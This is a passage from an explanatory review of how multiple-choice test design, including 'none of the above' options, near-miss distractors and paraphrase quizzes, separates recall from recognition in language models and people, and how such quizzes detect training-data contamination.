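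A stricter cut-off would improve that score, but the second person would then reject more keys that are present. Even with the halfway cut-off, they wrongly choose "none" about 32% of the time when it replaces a distractor instead of the key. A test needs both kinds of question, because if "none" were always right, anyone who noticed could score 100% without reading the other options.

Deleting the key doesn't always remove the convergence clue. Suppose the three remaining options are A C B D E, A B D C E and B A C D E. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C and two put C before D. The majority order is therefore A B C D E, which isn't listed, so a shrewd test-taker will choose "none". Crossing two changes avoids this, because the remaining options form the same pattern whether the writer deleted the key or a distractor.

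### How far do scores fall?

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the key with "None of the other answers" in two sets of exam questions. One was MMLU, which is public, with 13,346 suitable questions. The other was UNED-Access 2024, a private set of 950 suitable questions at university-entrance level from Spain. None of the questions used near misses. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 16 models on each set in its original language:

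| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, key deleted | Private set, original | Private set, key deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

Average accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 30%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that models lost an average of 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private set, with individual losses between 10% and 93%. The two models with the smallest losses, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the ones trained to reason before answering. Model size was a poor predictor of which models would do well.

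Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the larger loss on MMLU partly to contamination, since models had seen the public questions in training. This is plausible, but the two sets differ in other ways. Most models found the private questions slightly easier to begin with, and some of those questions have three options instead of four, which leaves fewer wrong answers to reject.

They also reported larger drops in the original language than in translation, as one would expect from contamination. But their own average drops were slightly larger in translation. For MMLU, they were 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and for the private set, 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. Their summary of the journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the differences between languages as minimal but still reports larger drops on public questions.

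They present the method as a way to tell reasoning from memorization. But exact memory is enough to pass this test, since a model that has memorized "Canberra" can detect that it isn't listed. A failure is better evidence that the model didn't compare the options with an answer of its own. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that models may choose whichever option looks least wrong without identifying it as clearly right.

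In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a random option with "None of the above", so the correct answer is removed from only a quarter of four-option questions on average. The 18 models they tested lost between 7 and 20 percentage points, with an average of 12. This is roughly in line with the larger drops above, because a 36-point fall on a quarter of the questions would lower the overall score by 9 points. On a group of harder benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning barely changed the average loss (5.2 points with it and 5.6 without), although several models lost only about 2 points when they reasoned.

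### When another option is still acceptable

Many exam questions ask for the best option rather than the only correct one. If a writer deletes the best treatment from a medical question, the second-best may become the right answer, which makes "none of the above" wrong.

Replacing the right answer with "None" often doesn't make "None" correct. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues made this change to 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and had a clinician check the results. "None" was the right answer in only 68 of them. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find best-answer questions, which ask for the best option rather than the only correct one, and left those unchanged. These made up about 20% of MMLU.

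Sánchez Salido and colleagues excluded only questions that already had options such as "none of the above" or "all of the above", so some of the drop they measured may come from models choosing an answer that was still acceptable. If this affected a fifth of the questions, it could explain at most 20 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 46-point fall on MMLU.

Scores also fell on the 68 questions that the clinician approved, even though all the models reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-R1 went from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79% and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. With so few questions, the size of each drop is uncertain. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's 9-point loss runs from 3 to 19 points.

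Near misses need the same check, because some of them, like "uptime" for "uptime -p", are also correct.

### Do models just avoid "none"?

A model may be able to produce the right answer and still avoid "none" because that option is seldom right in ordinary tests. People do this too, according to research that Elhady and colleagues cite. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which is hard to explain without some bias against the option.

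A rough calculation suggests that the bias could account for most of the drop in *WiCkeD* as well. The 18 models averaged 71% on the original questions. A model that scored 71% on a four-option test and never chose "none" would get about 56% after the change, because it would fail every question without a key and have one fewer distractor in the rest. The models actually averaged 58.5%. The comparison is loose because some benchmarks have more than four options and some questions asked for the best answer and were left unchanged.

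*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias more directly by hiding the question and showing models only three wrong options and "None of the provided options". Random guessing would select "none" 25% of the time, but GPT-5-mini chose it 5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2% and GPT-OSS-120B 16%. The prompt may have strengthened the bias because it told the models to recall the answer from a published test, where "none" had not been an option.

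*ReMedQA* also helps to show whether the models lacked the knowledge or struggled with the logic of rejecting options. It has seven versions of about 3,150 medical exam questions, including one without options and one that asks for the three wrong options instead of the right one. The table gives averages over three sets of questions:

| Model | No options | Four options | Find the three wrong options | "None" replaces the key |
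|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 88.9% | 82.2% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9% | 82.4% | 73.8% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 73.1% | 64.2% | 42.3% | 36.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 64.6% | 40.7% | 5.9% |

GPT-5-mini answered 85.8% of the questions correctly without options but only 64.1% when "none" replaced the correct option. So on at least 22% of the questions, it could produce the right answer but chose a wrong option when the right answer was missing. For MedGemma, the figure is at least 64%. Some of these questions may ask for the most appropriate treatment, where one of the remaining options is defensible, but lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for the drop.

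GPT-5-mini also found all three wrong options 90% of the time, which is some evidence that it has no general difficulty with questions about what to reject. The evidence is limited because a model can find the correct answer first and then list the other three, which it can't do when the correct answer has been removed.

MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, scored 5.9% with "none", while Gemma 3 4B itself scored 15.0%. The other two medical models also did worse on this version of the test than the general models they were based on, although one of the differences was less than a percentage point. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may lead models to assume that one of the options must be correct.

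These controls show that avoidance is a serious problem, but not how much of the drop it causes. A researcher could find out by comparing how often a model chooses "none" when that answer is right and when it is wrong. A model that avoids the option will rarely choose it in either case, and one that can't tell whether the key is missing will choose it about equally often in both. A model with exact memory will choose it often when it is right and almost never when it is wrong. *WiCkeD* reports average scores that combine the two cases, so they can't separate these explanations. Some quizzes on memorized texts add "none" as a fifth option, which at least gives a model a way to answer when it doesn't recognize any of the other four.

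### Asking with no options

Without options, a model has to recall the answer, and researchers can compare that answer with the one it picks from a list. Rana (2026) did this in *The Shape of Wisdom* with four small open models and 2,256 questions that had short factual answers, such as a person's country of citizenship or an athlete's sport.

When a model answered wrongly without options, Rana gave it the same question with four options in four different orders. The model counted as recognizing the answer if it chose correctly in at least three of the four. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 60% of its wrong answers, Qwen2.5 7B for 54% and Gemma 2 9B for 52%. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B managed only 6%. (Rana calls these wrong answers "near misses", but they have nothing to do with near-miss options.)

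Someone who guessed afresh each time would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the smallest model did hardly better than chance. The other three clearly did more than guess, but they may not have known the answers. One of Rana's questions, for example, asks which country Aníbal Ponce is a citizen of. The name sounds Spanish, so a model could choose Argentina if no other Spanish-speaking country were on the list.

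The list can also help by leaving out the wrong answer the model would otherwise give. Suppose the right answer is Argentina, but a model assigns similar probabilities to Chile and Argentina and answers Chile. It will get the question right from a list that includes Argentina but not Chile.

Rana found evidence of such close calls in the models' internal states, the long series of numbers that a model computes while processing a question. For each answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the states from all the questions a model had answered that way, then ranked the answers by how close their averages were to the state for a new question. When a model answered wrongly, the right answer typically ranked first or second if the model could recognize it, and between fourth and eighth if it could not.

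The models had not been given any options at that point, so this information can't have come from the list. In many cases their answers were already close to the right one. The distractors must affect how often the models then pick the right answer from a list, and a list that always included the model's own wrong answer would be a harder test.

### Who wrote this paper?

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between recall and recognition. They gave GPT-4o the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked it to name the authors. They then asked it to choose the authors from four equally long lists of names.

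At first, the three wrong lists contained random authors from the same field. Zhong and colleagues then tried two kinds of near miss, replacing one name in the correct list with either a random author from the field or a real collaborator of the paper's first author. The recall score in the table is the share of correct names among all names in either the model's answer or the true list. The other columns are adjusted for chance.

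| Citations | Recall | Random lists | One random replacement | One collaborator as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 65–128 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| More than 4,096 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For papers with two citations or fewer, GPT-4o could name almost none of the authors but still chose the right author list 84% of the time, before adjusting for chance. When the replacement names were collaborators, it was right about 65% of the time. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model mostly has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it.

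Real co-authors often come from the same country or research group, so their names may go together better than random ones. A model could then choose the most natural-looking list without knowing the paper. This is harder when the wrong options also use real collaborators, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

The near misses also have the convergence problem. Unless all three wrong lists replace the same name, the right list is the only one whose names all appear in other lists too. This could be why replacing one name at random made the test hardly more difficult than using completely random lists, even though the wrong lists were much closer to the right one. Papers with one author don't have this clue, and neither do two-author papers in the collaborator version, because only the second name can change. Scores for those papers alone, or scores with the titles hidden, would be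 better evidence of what GPT-4o can recall.

### Different words, or help from the list?

Even with a perfectly fair list, an answer in the model's own words can be right and still not match the key. This problem affected *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of Australian medical rules on subsidies, billing, vaccines and similar matters. Daniel Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 questions and scored the answers of 28 models by exact match, without using another model as judge.

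Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with the relevant rule in the prompt. In 684 of the 791 failures in the main comparison, the model was wrong from memory but right with the rule. In most failures, then, the model could apply the rule but had not recalled it.

In an early version of the test, some models seemed to fail even when given the rule. Epstein read their answers and found that many were correct but worded differently from the key. One model wrote "the entire limb" where the key was "entire_limb", and another used a different kind of dash in "2-6". So Epstein added lists of options to eleven questions, taking the distractors from the models' earlier answers or from real alternatives in the same rule.

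On one of these questions, accuracy rose from 0% when models answered from memory to 96% (27 of 28 models) when they chose from the new lists. Guessing can't explain this, since it would be right at most a quarter of the time on any of these lists. Epstein suggests that the models may have known the answer all along but worded it differently, or may have recognized it only when they saw it. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

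Other results from the same change favour wording as the explanation, at least for some questions. On nine of the eleven questions, the number of times a model was wrong both from memory and with the rule fell from 107 to 16. Software that ignored capitals, dashes and words like "the" would have accepted 25 of those 107 answers, and most of the rest were paraphrases. The models had the rule in front of them for one of the two attempts, so they needed a list less as a reminder. A list also doesn't always make a question easy. On another of the eleven, about a code for subsidized medicines, all 28 models were still wrong from memory.

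Regrading the old free-text answers by meaning could separate the explanations. If an answer marked wrong was actually right, the original grading was mistaken. If the answer was wrong but the model then chose correctly from the list, the list helped, whether by reminding the model of the answer or by letting it rule out the alternatives.

For questions asked without options in *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri and colleagues used language models as judges to grade the answers by meaning. One judge matched answers to options where possible, and agreed with people in 95.5% of 300 checks. A second judge decided whether unmatched answers were still medically valid. A doctor reviewed 200 of these decisions and found about 81% fully correct.

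With this more lenient grading, the gap between recall and recognition was small. GPT-5-mini scored 5 points higher with four options than with none, and Llama 3.3 70B less than 3 points higher. The small models did better without options, MedGemma by 5 points and Phi-3.5-mini by 9. The judges may have been too generous, but the distractors may also have led these models to miss questions they could have answered unaided.

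Near-miss questions need stricter grading. If a model writes out the Zoom procedure from memory, a grader should accept "press" for "tap" but reject an answer that swaps two steps. But grading too strictly will make recall look worse than it is, so the list of options will seem to have helped.

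## Which kinds of small change mislead people and models?

Two wrong options can be the same number of edits from the correct answer and still differ greatly in how tempting they are. Changing "tap" to either "press" or "avoid" replaces one word in a step, but only "avoid" would surprise someone who remembers what the step does.

### Replaced words

Askevold, Schumann-Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory retrieval with increasing task demand*, measured this difference with German sentences. They asked 35 young adults and 57 older adults (average ages 24 and 72) to memorize 75 sentences, shown for seven seconds each. After a 15-minute break, they saw 93 sentences one at a time and said whether each was old or new. One of the memorized sentences, in translation, was "The colleague with the black apron, whom waitress Gabi helps, cleans diligently downstairs."

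| Sentence in the test | Example of the change | Young adults correct | Older adults correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | | 74% | 71% |
| Entirely new | | 94% | 90% |
| Two words replaced | "apron" by "wig", "diligently" by "lazily" | 83% | 64% |
| One word replaced | "colleague" by "trainee" | 61% | 53% |
| One word replaced by a synonym | "black" by "dark" | 48% | 36% |

"Trainee" and "dark" are each a single substitution, so edit distance doesn't show that the synonym is more misleading. It misleads because it preserves the meaning, which is what people mostly retain. Sachs (1967), in *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, and several later researchers found that people forget a text's exact words and grammar much sooner than its content.

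Some people call a sentence "old" more readily than others, so the scores for altered sentences need to be compared with the scores for unchanged ones. The young adults accepted 74% of the unchanged sentences and at most 52% of those with a synonym, a gap of at least 22 points, so they had kept some memory of the exact words. The older adults accepted 71% and at most 64%, so their gap may have been as small as 7 points.

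As the altered sentences got closer to the originals, people became less confident in their correct answers and more confident in their wrong ones. Accuracy also fell more steeply among the 14 older adults who carried *APOE4*, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but they differed clearly from the other older adults only on the synonyms. The group was small and this last comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that very close distractors can reveal differences in memory that easier ones don't.

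Memory for exact words may also be better than older experiments suggested. *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading* points out that earlier tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. It cites a study in which people heard passages once, without trying to learn them, and later recognised their grammatical form more often than chance.

### Same words, different meaning

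Replacing words with synonyms keeps a sentence's meaning, but swapping two nouns can change the meaning even though the words stay the same. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* uses 94 sets of sentences that separate wording from meaning. One set starts from "the lawyer saved the author". Swapping the people gives "the author saved the lawyer", which has the same words but describes a different event. "The attorney rescued the writer" describes the same event as the original but shares only the word "the" with it.

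Someone who remembers only what happened should reject the swapped sentence but may accept the synonyms, while someone who remembers only which words occurred should do the reverse. A test writer can therefore use synonyms in questions about exact wording, but they make poor distractors in questions about facts because they are usually still correct. Swaps suit questions about who did what, but a person can reject them without remembering the wording.

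### Left and right

A mirror image is also a kind of swap, since it keeps every part of a picture but exchanges left and right. People often fail to notice the change, like the students who drew Lincoln facing the wrong way on the penny. Kraft and Jenkins review earlier experiments on this in *Memory for lateral orientation of slides in picture stories*. Standing, Conezio and Haber found in 1970 that people could recognise more than 90% of 2,560 photographs, and that reversing photographs did not make them harder to recognise. People could also report a photograph's original orientation fairly well after 30 minutes. A day later they were close to guessing the orientation, although they still recognised the photographs.

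In 1932, Frederic Bartlett found that people who had just seen a face picked its correct orientation from five options 40% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When they were wrong, they usually chose the mirror image of the correct answer.

Kraft and Jenkins suspected that people remember which way a picture faces when that affects its meaning. They showed 60 students 30 slides of three simple events: someone learning to skate, someone carrying a box from a shed to a car, and a snowball fight. The students then saw the slides again, half of them reversed, and said whether each was the same way round as before, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

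Students who had first seen every slide the right way round scored 94% on average, and putting the slides in random order made little difference. Kraft and Jenkins reversed half the slides before first showing them to other students, so the movement in the stories no longer made sense. Those students averaged 66%. In a second experiment, warning students about the test didn't help.

The 94% may overstate how well students remembered direction. In a third experiment, Kraft and Jenkins added new slides from the same events to the test, and students accurately judged which way round fitted the story, even though they could not have remembered the direction of slides they had never seen. For example, if the shed is on the left and the car on the right, a person carrying the box must be walking to the right. Students may have worked out the direction of many of the old slides in the same way,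 just as people can infer much of the order of the Zoom steps.

When young children reverse letters and digits, the mistake comes from memory rather than eyesight. In *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, Fischer and Luxembourger (2018) describe an experiment in which 299 children aged five and six reversed about 0.4% of characters when copying them, but more than 21% when writing them from memory. The copying task serves the same purpose as giving a language model the exact answer and asking it to find the matching option.

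Bartlett, Gernsbacher and Till found in *Remembering Left-Right Orientation of Pictures* that people classified identical copies more accurately than reversed ones. Seeing a picture twice mainly helped them recognise an identical copy, while waiting a week instead of three hours mainly made them worse at detecting a reversal. A test that showed people only the original pictures would therefore miss most of what they had forgotten. Similarly, the students who studied the 1941 dime forgot where its features went sooner than they forgot the features themselves.

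An experiment in Bartlett, Till and colleagues' *Age-related differences in memory for lateral orientation of pictures* comes closer to comparing two kinds of change directly. Young and elderly adults had to distinguish pictures they had seen from either reversed copies or new pictures that fit the same verbal description. The difference between the age groups was larger with the reversed copies. Age therefore seems to affect memory for how a picture was arranged more than memory for which picture it was.

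### Mirror images and replacements in one question

Shibata, Attaallah and colleagues (2024), in *Remote digital cognitive assessment reveals cognitive deficits related to hippocampal atrophy*, put both kinds of change into a single multiple-choice question. People saw pictures of 20 everyday objects for two seconds each, then had to find each one among eight pictures:

- the picture they had seen
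- its mirror image
- another object from the same category, and the mirror image of that object
- four pictures from a different category

A person's wrong answers show how much they have forgotten. Someone who remembers the object but not its direction will be right half the time and otherwise choose the mirror image. Someone who remembers only the category will choose among the four pictures in that category and be right a quarter of the time. Someone guessing blindly will choose a picture from the wrong category half the time.

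Shibata and colleagues gave the test to 54 healthy people and 21 patients with autoimmune limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that can damage the hippocampus. The patients did worse overall and stood out for choosing from the wrong category more often. They had more often forgotten the object altogether, not just the direction it faced. A test with only mirror images as distractors would have missed this, because someone who had completely forgotten the object would still have guessed right half the time.

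### Altered captions

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how different changes to a caption affect CLIP models, which compute how well a caption matches an image. In each of its 7,512 questions, the model has to choose which of two captions correctly describes an image. The wrong caption alters the correct one by replacing something, swapping two things or adding something. For example, a swap turns "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" into a caption in which the elephant stands behind the fence and looks at the woman.

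Earlier tests of this kind had a serious flaw, which was that the wrong caption could often be identified without the image. Their designers altered captions with simple rules, such as swapping two words, which produced sentences like "The grass is eating the horse." Hsieh and colleagues tried two programs that had no access to the images. One rated how plausible a caption was, and the other checked its grammar. On nine of ten tasks from the earlier tests, a program that used only the captions outscored the best of 17 CLIP models.

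The correct caption sounded more natural than the other one. This clue is different from convergence, because with only two captions, neither can be the most typical option. A test about procedures could have the same problem if swapping two steps at random produced an order that nobody would follow.

To fix it, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write altered captions that made sense. People then removed any that were still true of the image, which can happen when "girl" replaces "child". Finally, the researchers used two programs to compare how plausible and grammatical each correct caption and its altered version were. They dropped questions until those that favoured the correct caption balanced those that favoured the wrong one. Both programs then chose the correct caption between 49% and 50% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A writer of near-miss options could use the same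 method, though it removes only the clues that the chosen programs can measure.

The table shows the highest score that any of the 17 CLIP models reached for each kind of change:

| Change to the caption | People | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 100% | 97% |
| Replace an attribute | 99% | 88% |
| Replace a relation | 97% | 75% |
| Swap two objects | 99% | 67% |
| Swap two attributes | 100% | 75% |
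| Add an object | 99% | 93% |
| Add an attribute | 99% | 86% |

The models did worst on swapped objects, where their score of 67% is only 0.35 after adjusting for chance. A model that checks whether each word fits the image, but not how the words fit together, would produce this pattern. Both elephant captions mention a woman, a fence and an elephant, and all three are in the picture. If the altered caption had mentioned a giraffe instead, the same model could have rejected it easily. Replaced relations were nearly as hard as swaps, so the models seem to have trouble with how things are connected rather than with swapping itself.

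Training CLIP models on swapped captions helped much less than it first appeared to. On an older test with swapped captions, a model scored 69% after ordinary extra training and 94% when that training also included swapped captions. On the swaps in SugarCrepe, a newer test, the scores were 71% and 76%. The model trained on swaps had mostly learned to spot awkward captions. Training a language model on near misses made by a fixed rule could likewise raise its score without improving its memory.

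These CLIP models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The task also measures understanding rather than memory, because the model can see the image when it chooses a caption. SugarCrepe has no wrong captions made by leaving something out, and such captions would usually still be true.

### Missing parts

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether language models notice omissions by giving them an original document and a copy with parts deleted, then asking them to list what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of medical notes, summarises the results. Models found added material with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of text, but the scores fell by an average of 56.9% when material was deleted instead. A high F1 score means that a model found most of the changes and reported few that weren't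 there.

This difference is surprisingly large, since a simple program could find the missing parts by comparing the two documents. The cause may be attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each token to the others. Unlike added text, deleted text leaves the model no tokens to attend to. Putting a placeholder wherever text was missing helped, which fits this explanation. But a placeholder also marks where the text is missing, so the improvement doesn't prove that attention was the cause.

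AbsenceBench differs in two ways from a multiple-choice question with an option that leaves out a step. The multiple-choice options are short and appear together, so a model can find the missing step by comparing them and doesn't have to notice a gap in a long text. Comparing A B C D E with A B D E shows that only one includes C. But a test-taker in a memory test has to remember whether C belongs, whereas AbsenceBench gives the model the original. The low scores on AbsenceBench therefore don't show that options with a missing step are especially hard to reject.

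Omissions matter more when a test shows one version at a time. Every step in A B D E is correct and in order, so a person or model has to think of C to reject the list. A substituted option such as A B C D X contains a step that may look wrong by itself.

In the study of medical notes, models had to make this kind of judgment when they decided, without an answer key, whether a note left out important facts. In one example, a model that judged the whole note at once approved all three versions. A method that checked one fact at a time found a fact missing even from the version that was supposed to be complete, and a doctor agreed. Asking about each step of a procedure separately might help in the same way, but the questions would reveal the steps, so they could not test memory.

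*Bridging Consciousness and Cognition in Memory and Perception* describes an experiment in which people studied complex scenes and were then tested on scenes that were either identical or had something added or removed. A single difference is enough to prove that a scene has changed, but no single matching detail can prove that it hasn't. Consistent with this, people sometimes recollected that a scene was different but did not recollect that an unchanged one was the same. Because the experiment combined additions with removals, it can't show which kind of change people notice more easily.

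### Near and far replacements

When a wrong option is made by replacing a detail, how misleading it is depends on the substitute. In the test on paper authorship described earlier, GPT-4o did much worse when the wrong name was a real collaborator than when it was a random researcher from the same field.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked five small language models factual questions, then asked again while showing each model a wrong answer that supposedly came from a lookup tool. One model correctly answered from memory that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH. When the tool's answer was McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model switched to that answer.

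Near and far replacements were both the same type of answer as the correct one, but far replacements came from a clearly different period or country. For years, near replacements were off by 1 to 15 years and far ones by 80 to 400. For people, a near replacement usually had the same occupation as the right person and was born within 45 years of them.

When its first answer was right, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't trained to follow instructions, kept that answer 19.4 percentage points more often when the tool's replacement was far than when it was near. The four instruction-trained models showed no significant difference. With near replacements, they kept the right answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time, so they mostly deferred to the tool. When both the model's own answer and the tool's were wrong, all five models repeated far replacements less often than near ones.

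Distance therefore affected these models, but they usually still accepted the tool's answer. In a multiple-choice question, no option has a tool's authority, so distance may matter more. The answers were also mostly single names and dates, so replacing one changed the whole answer rather than one part of a longer sequence.

An earlier version of the same test gives clearer evidence that plausibility matters. Varlamov and colleagues replaced 271 of its 276 wrong answers with ones that two people had judged to be realistic output from a faulty tool. All five models then repeated wrong answers 15 to 22 percentage points more often. A substituted option that passes a program's plausibility check may therefore still be much too easy.

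### Comparing the three changes directly

The prediction for the five-step procedure was that substituted options would be the easiest to reject and transposed options the hardest, at least for someone who knows which steps belong. The SugarCrepe results partly agree, since models rejected replaced objects far more easily than swapped ones. The prediction fails for synonyms, as the German sentences show, because it depends on the new item looking out of place.

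None of these experiments tests swaps, omissions and replacements on the same remembered text, so comparisons between the three kinds of change are indirect. Differences in scores could come from the material, the format or the test-takers as easily as from the kind of change. For example, the 67% for swapped objects and the low scores for omissions come from different models doing different tasks, neither of which required memory of a text from training.

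A direct comparison for language models could use invented material, as Shepard (2026) does in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*. Shepard tested Llama 3.1 8B on short records about invented people, projects and places, so it could not know any of the facts from training. The wrong options had two levels of similarity to the relevant facts. To study memory, a researcher could train a model on such records and then test it without showing it the records.

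Each question would pair an exact sentence with one altered version, with two details swapped, one removed or one changed. With only two options, the correct one can't stand out as the most typical. The researcher would also test a copy of the model that had never seen the records, to measure the effect of any preference for longer or shorter options. Subtracting the copy's score from the trained model's would give a fairer estimate of how much memory helps the model reject each kind of change.

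## Can models pick out the exact wording of texts they were trained on?

Companies rarely disclose what they trained their models on, so outsiders have tried to find out by using multiple-choice tests in which some options are copies of the original text with words replaced. Test writers want to check for contamination, because a model that saw a test's questions in training can do well without having the skill being tested. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company used their books. In both cases, the idea is that a model trained on a text should be able to tell its exact wording from other versions with the same meaning.

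### The Data Contamination Quiz

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) turned this idea into a five-option question. One option is an item copied from a public dataset. Three others are versions of that item in which GPT-4 replaced some words with synonyms but kept the meaning and structure. The fifth is "None of the provided options". The model is given the dataset's name and has to pick the option that matches the dataset's text word for word.

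One item is a news summary about a hotel chain that "has announced it is investing £35m" in new and renovated hotels. In the altered versions, the chain has "revealed", "declared" or "announced" that it is "allocating", "investing" or "spending" the money. Each version changes several words, so it is a substituted option but not strictly a near miss.

To allow for position bias, Golchin and Surdeanu start with a quiz in which all four texts are synonym versions of the original, so the right answer is always "none". They then note which positions the model chooses fewer than 20 times in 100. In the second quiz, the original replaces the synonym version in one of those positions, where the model is unlikely to pick it because of position bias.

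GPT-4 answered 100 questions about AG News, a collection of news articles, as follows:

| Text in position B | A | B | C | D | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym version (first quiz) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| A different synonym version | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| The original | 6 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The middle row shows that GPT-4 wasn't simply reacting to a change of text, since it never chose the new synonym version in position B.

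GPT-4 chose the original 80 times when it was in position C and 75 times when it was in position D. Golchin and Surdeanu use the highest result, 88%, as their upper estimate of contamination. For the lower estimate, they use the formula for a chance-adjusted score but replace 1/N with the rate at which the model chose that position in the first quiz. That rate was 0 here, so both estimates are 88%. Using only the best position makes the estimate somewhat high, since the average of the three positions is 81%.

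On seven other sets of test items, GPT-4's upper estimates ranged from 51% to 95%. When Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 the beginning of an item and asked for the rest, it reproduced the rest exactly or almost exactly for between 0% and 15% of the items.

### Training a model on known texts

Outsiders can't check these estimates, because they don't know what OpenAI trained GPT-4 on. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore ran a controlled test with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They took two datasets that came out too late to be in either model's original training data. One was MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries, and the other was AuTexTification, a mixture of texts by people and by models. They trained separate copies of each model on 1,000 texts from each dataset, going through them three times, and then quizzed the models on 100 texts. The table gives the lower and upper estimates:

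| Model and dataset | All 100 texts seen | Half seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 86–87% | 46–49% | 0–3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 66–70% | 45–48% | 0–5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 84–85% | 46–48% | 0–2% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 73–74% | 44–47% | 0–2% |

When asked to reproduce the texts, the models managed no more than 1% in any condition. GPT-3.5 could pick out the wording of 87 meeting summaries but write out only one. This is good evidence that the quiz detects exposure, but not that the models had an exact record of each text, since slight familiarity could be enough to choose the right option.

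The estimates for the half-seen quizzes are also less accurate than they look. Golchin and Surdeanu's results imply that, in the AuTexTification quiz, GPT-3.5 chose 35 of the 50 originals it had seen and 13 of the 50 it had not. The total of 48 is close to the correct 50 only because the 15 it missed and the 13 it wrongly chose nearly cancel out.

The models chose 34 of 200 unseen originals (17%) in the four half-seen quizzes, and 12 of 400 (3%) in the quizzes where they had seen none of the texts. The set-up doesn't obviously explain this difference, so the true rate of false alarms is uncertain.

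### Testing for whole books

In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a similar question to look for copyrighted books in models' training data. They collected passages from 165 books, about 34 per book, and had Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each passage. In the main test, passages were about 128 tokens long, roughly a paragraph. The model being tested had to pick which of the four versions came word for word from the named book.

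The model answered every question with the four options in all 24 possible orders, so that any bias toward a position would even out. A book with 30 passages produced 720 answers, and its score was the share that were correct. Duarte and colleagues then compared the scores of older books with those of books published in 2023 or later, which the models could not have been trained on. An older book that scored much higher than the new ones had probably been in the training data.

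AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every older book scored higher than every new one. The average for five models was 0.92, ranging from 0.86 for GPT-3 to 0.97 for the largest Llama 2.

ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 chose the right passage from older books 72% and 73% of the time. When Duarte and colleagues gave them the first 32 tokens and asked them to continue, ChatGPT came close to the real text only 1% of the time and Claude 2.1 only 8%.

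Ten people who tried the same task averaged 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They did better on the new books than on the older ones, while the models did the reverse. Duarte and colleagues conclude that the older originals were not easier to tell from their paraphrases, so the models must have succeeded because of their training. The researchers acknowledge that some of the ten were not native speakers and may have struggled with the formal English of older books. Models may also use clues that people miss.

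All the models in these two studies are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But researchers still use both designs, and the objections to them apply to newer models too.

### Do models just prefer the original?

GPT-4 may have chosen the original news articles because they read better than the altered ones. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, argue that versions reworded with synonyms often sound less natural than the original. Golchin and Surdeanu had three experts check whether versions of 60 items kept the meaning and sentence structure, but the experts did not rate how natural the versions sounded.

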